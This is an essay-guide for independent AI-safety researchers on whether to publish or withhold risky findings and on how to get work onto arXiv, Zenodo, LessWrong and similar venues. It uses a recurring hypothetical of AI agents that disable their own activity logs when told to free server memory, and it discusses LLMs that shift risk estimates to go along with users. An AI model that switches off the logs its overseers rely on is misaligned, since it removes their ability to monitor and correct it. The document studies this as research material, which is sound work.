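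MIRI's experience with withholding research is hard to interpret. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* repeats a judgment from late 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI has since put policy and public communication first. But ambitious research often fails, whether or not it is kept secret. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a critic objected that withholding most of its work was a poor way for MIRI to raise money from the public, and asked for a list of projects and what each had cost. An employee replied that people overstate how much MIRI withheld out of fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear wasn't why it published no complete list. Outsiders still can't judge the unpublished work, so they can't tell whether more feedback would have helped it succeed.

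A third proposal is about secrets learned from other people. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* calls information an "exfohazard" if it is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads widely. Suppose the hobbyist tells an expert about the training trick, and the expert thinks it is trivial. Under the proposed rule, the expert still shouldn't pass it on unless they already knew about it or later find it independently. Otherwise, people with unusual worries could never safely consult anyone who disagreed with them.

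Without the exception, a stranger could make birds a forbidden subject by declaring them hazardous. But the post acknowledges that the exception has a weakness. Hearing about the trick may steer the expert's own research toward it, and a few months later they may sincerely believe that they found it independently.

### What one person can copy

The hobbyist can write a list of who knows what, like Conjecture's, in five minutes. Hobbyists often discover while writing it that the finding is less secret than they thought. The list should include any AI service that helped with the work, because someone who developed the trick in conversation with a commercial chatbot has already sent it to a company, which may keep the conversation. It should also include any public code repository or shared cloud folder that contains the trick.

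Labels also work for one person, as long as they apply to whole projects. Conjecture found individual ideas very hard to keep track of. The hobbyist could mark the project secret while testing it and set a date to reconsider, much as Conjecture planned to review its policy every quarter.

A coordinator is more useful to a person working alone than to a company, because someone working alone has no colleagues who might object. The coordinator could be a sensible friend who agrees in advance to hear the case for publishing and argue against it. The friend needs to know what the method lets people do, how easily they could do it, and who it might harm, but doesn't need the code or even an exact description of the method.

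A hobbyist can borrow MIRI's habit of separating research from publication. Many people post their results as they go, so they publish a method before they have thought about whether they should. Working in a private folder until the tests are done avoids this, and most of the work can still be published later.

Much of the rest doesn't apply to independent researchers. A company can make employees sign nondisclosure agreements and dismiss anyone who deliberately breaks them, while the hobbyist has only a friend's promise. MIRI's researchers could criticize one another's secret work, and a chatbot can't replace that criticism for someone working alone. Secrecy therefore has much greater drawbacks for an independent researcher than for either organization.

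### The case for openness

The strongest reason for most independent researchers to publish is that they are probably wrong, and secrecy keeps them from finding out. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) argues that people often can't tell just from hearing a supposedly dangerous idea whether it would work, and that many clever ideas in machine learning have failed in practice or at larger scale. Many ideas that sounded stupid have also worked. A stranger reading a public post may spot a bug in the work in ten minutes. Without the post, the researcher might keep a worthless finding secret for years, and perhaps turn down other work because of it.

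Researchers can get some of this criticism without publishing, by running better tests or asking a few people in private. A few readers will miss problems that a larger audience would catch, but the larger audience becomes less necessary as the evidence improves. Publishing a trick that has failed every serious test is harmless and mostly pointless. Once a trick has survived several independent tests, the author no longer needs the public to tell them whether it works, and publishing it is most dangerous. The need for criticism is therefore a good reason to publish weak findings but a poor reason to publish well-tested methods.

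Publishing also helps defenders. A company that tests its open-weight model will underestimate the risk if a simple trick makes the model much more capable afterward. Governments and other testers have the same problem. Warning them privately works much better for a researcher they already know. A hobbyist may write to five of them and hear nothing, and then a public account may be the only warning that anyone notices. That account can often describe the effect without explaining how to produce it.

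Another argument for publishing is that somebody else will find the same thing anyway. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too risky to release, and outsiders replicated it within months. If an AI agent found a trick overnight, anyone running a similar program could probably find it too.

Keeping quiet can still achieve something, even though this argument is often right about the eventual outcome. In the example with 20 people, if one person who is about to publish holds back, there is a 38% chance that none of the other 19 will publish and the trick will stay private. With 100 people, that chance drops below 1%, and only the delay is worth anything. Rediscovery also isn't always quick. Neither of the models that Epoch AI tested came close to matching the human training method.

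The last objection to secrecy is that it harms the community that practices it. Critics of how effective altruists handle biosecurity complain that newcomers can't learn what is safe to discuss, because the experts can't safely discuss the examples. The newcomers therefore defer to a few senior people without understanding their reasons, and many settle on the same short list of approved projects. Advocates who can't explain why they want a policy also make outsiders suspicious. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz's related argument that people with access to secrets gain status from it and so have a personal reason to think secrecy is necessary. An AI safety field run this way would be particularly bad for independent researchers, who would have no access to the secrets.

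I̶t is harder to apply this to a single decision.

One hobbyist who keeps one method private is unlikely to create a culture of deference, and even the critics in biosecurity mostly ask for clearer written guidance, a hotline and a closed forum, rather than for everyone to publish everything. But habits spread, and Bostrom suggests that perhaps the best reason for uncompromising openness is that norms of honesty are fragile and convenient exceptions weaken them. Conjecture's answer was to keep secrets without lying about them. If asked directly, employees were to admit that they were withholding something and explain why.

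An independent researcher should lean toward publishing. The case for withholding a method is strong only when independent tests support it, other people could use it with few resources, and it would help them do harm much more than it would help anyone prevent harm. Few findings meet all three conditions.

### Between publishing and silence

A researcher whose finding does meet them still has several choices.

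Researchers can publish the result without the method if people can use the result alone to protect themselves and it gives little hint of how to reproduce it. The hobbyist might report that a small open-weight model can work unsupervised for twice as long as its developer measured, so that testers allow a wider safety margin. Readers have no reason to believe this from a stranger, so it helps if an expert who has seen a blind test will confirm it publicly. But if the trick is a small variation on a well-known technique, the announcement alone could prompt many people to look for it, and an automated search might find it within days. In that case, the hobbyist should keep the result private too.

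Showing the finding to two or three trusted readers is the best choice when the researcher is unsure whether it is real or how dangerous it is. This also reduces the curse. Suppose each of the 20 people consults two readers and publishes only if at least two of the three approve. If each person, readers included, has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving, the chance that any group publishes falls from 64% to about 14%.

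Unfortunately, 40 more people now know the method. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the overall chance that it gets out is about 42%. If each has a 2% chance, it is about 61%, and the readers have achieved almost nothing. So it is better to tell them first what the method does, and explain how it works only to those who need that to give useful advice. If the first readers see no serious danger, the researcher can gradually tell more people.

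Delay is most useful when somebody can use the time, for example to test existing models against the trick or to build a safeguard. It also suits a researcher who has only just found something and is too excited or frightened to judge it well, because they can still publish next month and publication can't be undone. But as MIRI acknowledged, delay leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort finding it again. A researcher who mainly fears losing credit doesn't have to rush, because they can prove the date of a finding without publishing it. As with a fix, it helps to set a deadline in writing.

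Finally, they can drop the idea. This is reasonable when the method would be easy to misuse, nobody could do much to defend against it, and its benefits are small or available another way. The hobbyist can put the code on an encrypted drive and work on something else, without needing to destroy anything or swear anyone to secrecy. A trick for getting more out of this year's small models will probably matter much less once next year's are out, so the loss may not be large.

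## How does arXiv endorsement work, and whom does it stop?

People publishing a finding about AI usually want it on arXiv, where other AI researchers look for new work. A paper there also seems more respectable than one on a personal website. arXiv board member Greg Morrisett told FQxI, an institute that supports physics research, that people often take arXiv papers "as gospel" even though nobody has reviewed them.

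An independent researcher needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author before submitting a first paper in a subject. Getting one can take a few minutes for researchers who know a suitable author, but may take months for those who don't, however good their finding is.

### Getting an endorsement

The researcher registers an account, starts a new submission and picks a category. If the account needs an endorsement, arXiv emails the researcher a link and a six-character code to forward to a possible endorser. That person enters the code on a form, chooses whether to endorse, and can add a comment. The researcher needs only one endorsement.

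An endorsement covers one "domain", a group of related subjects. Most of arXiv's large subject areas are single domains, though arXiv splits general physics into its branches. Someone with an endorsement for quantitative biology would need another to submit to condensed matter physics.

Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the domain, submitted between three months and five years ago. The number varies by subject, but arXiv sets it so that active scientists with a few years in the field should qualify if they have registered as authors of their papers. A PhD student near the end of their course may well be able to endorse, even though a professor who stopped publishing six years ago can't. Readers can check who qualifies through the link labelled "Which of these authors are endorsers?" on each abstract page.

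arXiv wants endorsers either to know the person or to see the paper. They don't need to read it closely or check the results, but they should make sure that it suits the subject. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has no connection to current research. A paper on deceptive agents that cites no earlier work on deception could fail this test even if its experiments are sound.

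An author who doesn't want to endorse a researcher can ignore the request. If the author refuses on the form instead, arXiv records a negative vote. arXiv doesn't tell the researcher, who may still guess. It is unclear how much a negative vote counts if someone else later endorses the researcher.

Endorsers also have a duty to keep the draft confidential, as a journal's reviewers do.

### After the endorsement

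Endorsement only allows the researcher to submit, and arXiv can still reject the paper. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that established authors whose earlier papers caused no problems usually get through, while new authors "get a closer look". In most cases, he says, the moderator glances at the title and abstract, and often knows the people involved. Moderators hold a smaller share of papers for further checks because they might contain something odd, be what Sigurðsson calls "completely deranged rubbish", or belong in another category.

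A moderator won't know the programmer whose home-built agent switched off its own log, so the paper's title and abstract matter a lot. "Emergent self-preservation in a recursive home intelligence" invites suspicion, while "Agents with server access disable logging when told to free memory" describes the same behavior and looks like research.

arXiv may decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, that only proposes research, or that needs a lot of revision. It also expects a fairly neutral tone and no extraneous political statements, so the programmer should leave out a closing appeal to ban such agents.

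Moderators give no feedback on the papers they decline. The researcher can appeal, but arXiv sometimes requires a journal to accept the paper before it will consider the appeal, and its decision is final. arXiv is also likely to examine that researcher's later submissions more closely, so a rushed first paper can make it harder to post a better one later.

### How the rules tightened

Much of this system is old, but arXiv made several related rules stricter between October 2025 and October 2026.

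| Date | Change | Effect on an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Survey articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first | Large for general arguments, little for experiments |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address is no longer enough to get an endorsement | Mostly indirect |
| February 2026 | Every paper needs a full English version | More work for people who write in another language |
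| May 2026 | Unchecked LLM output can bring a one-year ban | Large for anyone who lets an agent write the paper |
| 1 October 2026 | Each author may submit two new papers a month and have three active at once | Very small |

**Position papers.** A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new research. *Attention Authors*, arXiv's announcement of the October 2025 change, says that arXiv's computer science section will consider a position paper only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it. According to 404 Media, authors must also send proof of the review, and arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which LLMs had made easy to produce.

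**Institutional addresses.** Before January 2026, a newcomer with a university email address could post without asking anyone for an endorsement. Now, Jones (2026) explains, first-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section don't. Mathematics had already made a similar change. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, a person may still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Months after the January change, arXiv's general instructions still described automatic endorsement for most people at known institutions, so newcomers shouldn't rely on that text.

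The January rule mainly affected students and staff at universities, because hobbyists without an institutional email address already needed a personal endorsement. But it probably made it harder for hobbyists to get one, since new PhD students now have to ask the same authors. The automatic route in mathematics doesn't help hobbyists, even those who have co-authored a paper, because it requires an institutional email address.

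**English versions.** arXiv now requires a full English version of each paper, where it used to require only an abstract in English. Physics Today reports that about 1% of submissions are in other languages, so the change affects few people. Anyone who uses an LLM to translate should check the result carefully, partly because of the next rule.

arXiv bans an author for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a model wrote, according to *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, July 2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left behind, such as a note telling the author to put in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. It typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

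After a one-year ban, the author can ask arXiv to reinstate them. In some cases arXiv will then require their submissions to have already passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, and it typically lifts this condition after three such papers. A professor might produce three in a year, but someone who works on AI in the evenings could need five years or never manage it, so a one-year ban may in practice be permanent.

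Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Their doubt is reasonable, but an author would be foolish to count on going unnoticed, because an invented reference remains in the public paper for anyone to find. Before submitting, the researcher should open every reference and confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it.

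Authors may still use an LLM in their research and writing if they report any significant use, take full responsibility for the result, and don't list the model as an author.

### Why arXiv restricts newcomers

When Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991, it received about ten papers a month and ran on a computer under his desk, according to *Spinout FAQ*, which arXiv wrote when it left Cornell University this year. Sigurðsson recalls that the early users were professional researchers who risked their reputations whenever they posted. The site needed little filtering because colleagues would criticize a physicist who posted nonsense.

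Ginsparg has called arXiv's way of screening people "career review", as distinct from peer review. It relies on a person's standing among other researchers, which is much quicker to check than a proof or an experiment. But it works badly for people no other researcher knows, who also have less reputation to lose.

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, about 26,000 in September 2025, and over 40,000 in September 2026. Gault (2026) reports that submissions in computer science have sextupled. If arXiv's staff of nearly 30 had handled all of the September 2026 support tickets themselves, each would have had about 300. Rejections have also risen, mainly among new submitters, and the number of papers that moderators hold for review has grown even faster.

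Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said in a news item carried by Library Learning Space (2026) that a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated. He said the January rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish to start their careers. Asking a real person for an endorsement takes time and, even with an LLM's help, is slightly embarrassing.

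The endorsement rule hasn't stopped submissions from growing, though they could have grown faster without it. Many of the weak papers come from people who can already submit. When arXiv introduced its monthly limit in October, Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its editorial advisory council, blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" who each send in many low-quality papers. Gault quotes him as saying that this can delay better papers by days or weeks. Endorsement does little to limit such authors, because once they have it they can keep submitting in that domain without asking again. Boboris, writing for arXiv, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

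### Objections from people outside

The usual complaint is that endorsement tests whether somebody has contacts. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, mindcrime, supported arXiv's reasons for the January rule but found it "very distressing" to think how much harder it would make a first submission for independent researchers. They thought the rule was probably worth the added difficulty, though that was little comfort to people scrambling for an endorsement.

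A PhD student can ask someone down the corridor for an endorsement, but an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. Suppose each author has a 10% chance of agreeing, and the researcher waits two weeks for each answer. Writing to one author at a time would take ten requests and about 20 weeks on average, and about a third of researchers would still have no endorsement after ten requests. Writing to three at a time would shorten the average to about seven weeks.

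The chance that an author agrees could be much lower than 10%. Authors have no obligation to endorse anyone, and arXiv tells them not to if they feel uncomfortable for any reason. Some turn down every stranger. That's understandable, because a busy author gets nothing in return, can't easily tell a careful hobbyist from a careless one, and could have their right to endorse suspended. But if most authors reason this way, the researcher has to find one of the few who don't.

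*Open Letter* (2026) is by an independent researcher who told arXiv in January that the endorsement rule puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage. The researcher asked six questions about how arXiv governs the rule and suggested a provisional kind of submission, which arXiv would hold while its own reviewers assessed it. According to the letter, arXiv didn't engage with the substance. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

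arXiv's published defense of the system is brief. It acknowledges that the system may be imperfect, argues that endorsement keeps papers relevant at a much lower cost than peer review, and points out that people who fail to get one can still use their own websites or submit to journals.

Moderators might be able to handle the provisional submissions. If there were 1% as many as the papers arXiv receives now, that would be about 400 a month, little more than one for each volunteer moderator. But nobody knows whether the number would be 400 or 10,000. A route that requires no contacts would appeal to hobbyists with careful work, but also to the people endorsement was meant to discourage, and an AI agent could fill in the form.

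arXiv has a much weaker case for refusing to help a disabled person. Staff could introduce someone who can't reasonably approach strangers to a willing endorser, who would then apply the ordinary test. That wouldn't let anyone skip the check, and the number of requests would probably be small.

Endorsement is close to useless for separating real safety findings from false alarms, because endorsers don't check whether results are true. A well-connected person can post a false alarm more easily than a stranger can post a real finding. Endorsement is fairly good at stopping people who haven't read anything in the field or can't persuade anyone in it to look at a draft. That group includes many people with mistaken findings, but also some with good ones, particularly those who live far from any research community.

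### When the paper describes a danger

The position-paper rule matters most for general arguments, such as the retired engineer's forty pages on deception, which contain no experiment. Even with an endorsement, the engineer would probably have to get the paper through peer review before arXiv's computer science moderators would consider it. Adding a token experiment is unlikely to change their minds. Deriving one surprising prediction from the argument and testing it properly could produce a research article, which would also be much more useful to readers than the forty pages.

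The programmer with the log has an experiment, but a report of one agent misbehaving on one server may be too thin to interest anyone. arXiv has complained about a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". The same test on four models, with a few different instructions, has a better chance.

Publishing a result without its method is harder, because arXiv expects papers to be self-contained. A moderator might see a paper that doesn't explain how the hobbyist's training trick works as an advertisement or a claim that nobody can check. It would probably be better as a short public statement elsewhere.

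Anyone with a dangerous method should decide whether to publish it before looking for an endorser, because asking for an endorsement usually means sending the draft to strangers, who could leak it. Endorsers are supposed to keep the draft confidential, but if one leaks it, arXiv can do little except stop them from endorsing.

An endorser may also run the draft through an AI tool. The software researcher Martin Monperrus, who publishes his conditions for endorsing strangers, asks for the full draft, not just an abstract. He skims it and runs an automated AI review that checks for basic soundness, clarity and fit with the subject. This is sensible for ordinary papers, but if the draft describes a dangerous method, the review creates another copy of it, possibly on a company's servers.

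A researcher can avoid most of this. Endorsers may either know the person or see the paper, so a friend who publishes in the field can endorse the researcher without reading the draft. An expert who has already assessed the finding in private can also endorse them. The researcher could also get endorsed earlier for a harmless paper, then submit the sensitive one in the same domain without asking anybody. That is convenient, but it removes one of the few chances for another person to object.

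Moderators may not fill that gap. They treat submissions as confidential, but arXiv's examples of reasons for declining a paper don't include danger.

Researchers also can't take a paper back once it is public. Until arXiv announces a submission, its author can delete it or return it to draft. That may leave only a few hours, because papers often appear overnight, although moderators may hold a new author's paper for longer. *Withdrawing an article* explains that after the announcement, the author can only add a new version that marks the paper as withdrawn. Anyone can still download the full text of earlier versions. *Submission Version Availability* says this is because arXiv considers each public version a permanent part of the scientific record. arXiv will consider removing a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to license it.

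Withdrawing a dangerous paper could even draw attention to it. The author has to give a specific reason, which arXiv displays on the paper's page, just above the links to the earlier versions. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) have collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and their withdrawal comments to help people study retractions. Someone could easily search such comments for the word "dangerous".

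### Making a proper request

The best person to ask is someone in the field whom the researcher already knows, or otherwise someone whose work the paper uses. The researcher can open the abstract page of each recent arXiv paper they cite, follow the link there to see which authors can endorse, and find the submitter's email address under "Submission history". If a paper cites nobody who could plausibly endorse it, the author may not have read enough yet.

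arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of endorsers at once or to ask the same person repeatedly. Two or three separate messages, each written for its recipient, should be fine. arXiv's general advice is to send a copy of the paper with the request, while its mathematics page makes this optional. With a harmless paper there is no reason to hold it back, because an author who doesn't know the researcher needs to see it anyway.

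The programmer with the log might write this to an invented researcher:

> **Subject:** arXiv endorsement request for a paper on agents that disable logging
>
> Dear Dr Lindqvist,
>
> I'm a programmer without a university post. I have written an eleven-page paper about AI agents that switch off their own activity logs, using the test from your 2025 paper.
>
> I told agents built on four different models to free up memory on a server. They stopped the logging program in 61 of 100 runs. When I added a sentence saying that the logs were essential, they stopped it in 3 of 100. I think most of the problem is careless instructions, not an attempt to hide, and the paper says so.
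>
> I would like to submit it to arXiv's artificial intelligence category and need an endorsement from someone who publishes in the field. arXiv asks endorsers to check that a paper suits the subject, not that its results are right.
>
> The draft is attached, and the code and all 200 logs are at the link below. I used an LLM to write some of the test code, which I checked by hand and mention in the paper.
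>
> arXiv's request email, with the endorsement code, is below my name. If you would rather not do this, there is no need to reply.
>
> [Name, link to code and logs, arXiv's email]

The message explains why it was sent to Dr Lindqvist in particular, and the results take ten seconds to read. It also claims less than the programmer may once have hoped, which will probably reassure a researcher who gets many alarming emails. The last line is polite, and it also takes pressure off her. Someone who feels pressed for an answer might use the form to refuse, which would leave a negative vote on record.

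The programmer should be just as plain about having no affiliation when registering with arXiv. *Identity and Affiliation* warns that misrepresenting an affiliation can lead to immediate and permanent suspension, and that a claimed affiliation should be current. A university the programmer left eight years ago doesn't count. An "institute" that consists of a website and a logo probably doesn't either, and claiming it would be risky.

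If nobody answers, the programmer can wait two weeks and try two or three other people. After several rounds, the programmer should consider asking a friend whether the abstract is the problem. An AI review like Monperrus's is also worth running before the next round, if the programmer uses it to find faults rather than praise.

Researchers without an endorsement can also have an endorsed co-author submit the paper, because arXiv requires endorsement only from the person who submits. The co-author has to have done real work on the paper, such as designing a better comparison or rerunning the tests, because they share responsibility for everything in it. Adding a respected researcher's name without asking them is serious misconduct. Finding a collaborator is usually harder than finding an endorser, but a collaborator who reruns the experiments may discover that the finding is wrong, which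 an endorser almost never does.

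## Where can the work go without an endorsement, and will anyone read it?

The programmer whose agent switched off its log can publish the result on a personal website in minutes, or submit it to one of several other sites that don't require an endorsement. Most of these sites have become stricter, largely for the same reason as arXiv. engrXiv's *AI slop* (2025) reports that monthly submissions to this engineering preprint server rose from an average of 60 to nearly 200, many of them from "so-called 'independent researchers'" who may not be real people. An honest hobbyist who uses that description therefore starts at a disadvantage.

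### The options compared

Zenodo is a general research repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. SocArXiv is a preprint server for the social sciences. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site of LessWrong for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The times given for workshops and journals are only typical values.

| Venue | Who screens it | How fast | Can the author take it down? | Likely readers |
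|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Software and staff, mostly for spam | Online at once, but a new account may wait a week for full visibility | Yes for 30 days, then on request | People with the link |
| SocArXiv | Volunteer social scientists | About 3 days | Rarely | Social scientists |
| LessWrong | A detector for AI writing, then staff | No fixed time | Usually | People who follow AI risk closely |
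| Alignment Forum | Members and moderators, who pick posts from LessWrong | No fixed time | Usually | AI safety researchers |
| EA Forum | Moderators | No fixed time | Usually | Effective altruists, including some funders |
| Workshop | Two or three reviewers | One to three months | Usually, until acceptance | Specialists at the event |
| Journal | An editor and reviewers | Several months or more | Usually, until acceptance | Specialists |
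| arXiv, through a co-author | The co-author, then moderators | Often days, once the paper is ready | No | AI researchers |
| Personal site | Nobody | Minutes | Yes | People the author tells |

Taking a page down doesn't remove the copies that other people, web archives and AI companies have already made.

### Zenodo and OSF

Zenodo is probably the easiest repository for an independent researcher to use. It gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. Its moderators aren't subject experts and don't judge whether the science is right, but they do remove some material. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* rules out opinion pieces and manifestos with no research component, as well as AI-generated work without a verifiable basis in human research. The retired engineer's forty pages on deception might count as an opinion piece.

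Zenodo lets depositors use an LLM to write code, edit prose or help analyze data, as long as they check the result. It asks them to disclose any substantive use, but won't remove a record just because they didn't (*What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*).

Anyone can open a Zenodo account, but the site's spam filter counts a university email address in the user's favor and a Gmail address against them. To offset this, *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* recommends a specific title, a full name, links to related work and an ORCID (a free identifier for researchers). Until Zenodo approves an account, it may keep the user's uploads out of search engines and rank them lower in its own search, according to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*. If the software refers an account to a human, the wait is normally under a week, according to *How long does it take to be safelisted?*.

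Mistakes are easier to correct on Zenodo than on arXiv. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains that authors can delete a record themselves for 30 days, and after that must send a short justification. A placeholder page remains so that citation links still work. *Can I restrict the visibility of my record?* (2026) says that authors can also hide the files at any time, which is the quickest remedy if they realize an upload contains something dangerous.

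Zenodo can remove records too, so it's wise to keep a copy elsewhere. In June 2026 it blocked one depositor and told them privately that their work was substantially AI-generated, but the public page listed the reason as "out of scope".

Older guides often recommend OSF, a free service from the nonprofit Center for Open Science, but much of that advice is out of date. OSF's general preprint server stopped taking submissions in August 2025. Two months later, the Center made the suspension indefinite, partly because of AI-generated content (*Update on the Future of OSF Preprints*, 2025). Fourteen community-run servers remain open. The Center also announced in *OSF is Changing* that users would be unable to start new projects from 16 November 2026 and that existing projects would become read-only after 19 February 2027. OSF still takes preregistrations, so the programmer could record a prediction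 there and put the data on Zenodo.

### SocArXiv's pause

In November 2025 SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI. Its director, Philip Cohen, writes in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that for about three months it turned away papers that tested AI models, proposed new ones or theorized about the future of AI. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society. The pause was meant to relieve the volunteer moderators, encourage people to submit AI papers elsewhere, and leave time to write a policy.

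SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 March, lets authors use LLMs for translation, copy-editing, data analysis and literature searches if they disclose it. They may not use LLM-written passages verbatim, invent survey respondents, or "interview" an LLM as if it were a person. The site also excludes superficial "proposed framework" papers with big claims, whether a human or a machine wrote them. Moderators watch for grand theories, "fanciful equations" and papers split into many short sections with bullet points.

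The last sign, short sections with bullet points, is weak by itself because many honest people write that way. SocArXiv has an appeal form. Its moderators may use software to help assess a paper, but they don't defer to it. According to the policy, LLMs may learn the rules and produce papers that follow the letter of them.

SocArXiv is a social science archive, so it's the wrong place for most findings about a home-built system. The programmer's log test is computer science, but a survey of how hobbyists supervise their agents would fit well. Authors also can't stay anonymous there, because the *Moderation Policy* (2025) bans pseudonyms and requires a public ORCID profile in the author's name.

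### A newcomer's first post on LessWrong

LessWrong is harder to get into than Zenodo, but its readers are much more likely to care about an agent that disables its own log. A staff member reviews each new user's first post or comment before it appears. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that moderators block weak posts but list them publicly, usually with a reason. This spares readers from having to look at weak posts and vote them down, while still letting them catch moderators' mistakes.

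The standard reasons for rejecting posts are a good checklist for a first draft. Moderators reject posts that repeat beginners' material about AI, ignore earlier discussion of the subject, or take too long to reach their point. They also reject posts with muddled reasoning, such as a basic misunderstanding of how LLMs work. A newcomer can read twenty rejected posts in an evening and see which faults their own draft shares.

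The moderators advise newcomers to start with something short, so that they don't write thousands of words before learning of a serious problem. An author who disagrees with a rejection has considerably more options than arXiv offers, and can message the moderators, raise it in the monthly open thread, or write a post about it.

The public list has one serious drawback, which is that anyone can read the rejected posts, so nobody should submit a dangerous method just to find out what the moderators think of it.

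### Light and heavy editing

LessWrong tightened its rules on AI writing in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put "LLM output" in marked blocks that name the model. This covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterward, and text a person wrote but an LLM substantially revised. It doesn't cover code or human writing that an LLM edited lightly. Authors may also use facts and arguments that an LLM helped them find, if they put them in their own words.

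The policy's footnote on "substantially" reads "We'll know it when we see it." A moderator commented that the boundary is somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. So the programmer could accept a corrected comma or a clearer verb from an LLM, but shouldn't paste in an introduction it has rewritten.

The rule exists because readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes. An LLM that edits a draft can change its claims without the author noticing. "The agent stopped the logging program in 61 of 100 runs" might become "the agent consistently evades oversight", and the programmer would have to defend a claim they never meant to make.

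Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher of AI models' inner workings, objected that the policy treats very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a rough draft, has an LLM clean it up in his style, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rules seemed to require him to label several popular posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the site's detector had scored them zero. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood behind every word. A moderator answered that people, including many established users, are surprisingly bad at judging this about their own posts, and that the many newcomers arriving each day were worse.

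A newcomer shouldn't count on the leniency Nanda received. The site now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, and the moderators planned to lower it. A newcomer who puts most of a post in marked blocks is also "pretty unlikely" to get it approved. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which sets out the earlier rules, has a note barring first-time writers from using any AI text. The simplest course is to write every sentence by hand.

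AI-text detectors make mistakes. One newcomer, who said they had used no AI, complained that other detectors had flagged three of their papers as likely AI-written. They worried that such tools penalize people who naturally write formal, well-organized prose. An author whose work is wrongly flagged should write to the moderators instead of adding deliberate errors.

### One paper, several filters

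*The Alignment Paradox* reports long conversations in which its author questioned Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini about the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. The models' final estimates ranged from 55% to 80%, and Gemini's rose from 30% to 80% during the conversation. After LessWrong rejected the paper, the author asked there for an arXiv endorsement in artificial intelligence. The author explained that LessWrong's policy excluded research that treats LLMs as test subjects, and that arXiv was the right place for such work.

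The notice on the rejected draft gives a different reason. It is an automated rejection for work that is LLM-generated, heavily co-written by an LLM or "otherwise reliant" on one. *The Alignment Paradox* says in a note that Claude helped structure the findings, format tables and draft sections of the analysis. The author's account may still be right, because LessWrong has more than one version of the paper and a moderator may have given the other reason for another version.

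The author lacked an endorsement for arXiv. SocArXiv's current policy would exclude the paper because it bans dialogues that treat LLMs as people. Zenodo might accept it, because its rules allow research on generative models with clearly described methods.

None of these filters tests for what is probably the paper's main weakness, which is that LLMs tend to go along with their users. An estimate that climbs from 30% to 80% under sustained argument may reflect the model's suggestibility more than the risk. The author could start 100 fresh conversations, argue for a higher estimate in half of them and a lower one in the other half, and compare the results. If the estimates moved in the direction argued in both halves, that would be a modest but real finding about LLMs, and an endorser could understand it in a minute.

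### The neighboring forums

Newcomers generally can't post directly on the Alignment Forum. They post on LessWrong, and a member or moderator may promote the post. The criteria for promotion have never been very clear, so it is better not to count on it.

The EA Forum is more permissive about AI writing. Since July 2026 it has run posts through a commercial detector, Pangram, and labelled those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label before publishing by saving a draft. New users may still have to wait for a moderator. *Forum update new features December 2020* (2020) reports that the site hid their posts until somebody had reviewed them.

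Readers also screen posts once they appear. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* is by a daily reader who wanted to give newcomers a chance but faced perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, most with long, vague titles. The reader found that a long, complicated post from a brand-new user was usually AI-generated and a waste of time if nobody had upvoted it. A careful forty-page argument from the retired engineer would look the same in that list.

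### Workshops, journals and co-authors

Workshops are small meetings, often attached to a large machine learning conference. Their reviewers frequently don't see authors' names, so a missing affiliation matters less than almost anywhere else. Many workshops also let authors publish the same work in a journal later. The drawbacks are fixed deadlines and an attendance fee that can be several hundred dollars.

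A journal takes longer but usually gives more detailed criticism. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is a sensible first choice for a small, careful experiment because it doesn't require a result to be important. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested.

Both routes often use the website OpenReview, where a new account without an institutional email address may wait up to two weeks for approval, so a hobbyist should register well before the deadline. Some venues make submissions public during review, so anyone with a sensitive paper needs to check the venue's policy before submitting.

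A co-author who can already submit to arXiv brings the widest technical audience, along with readers who recognize the co-author's name. The co-author also has a reason to look for errors, because their own reputation is at risk. A personal site provides neither the audience nor the error-checking, but it works well for a clear page that the researcher can link to from emails and correct at any time.

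### Proving a date without publishing

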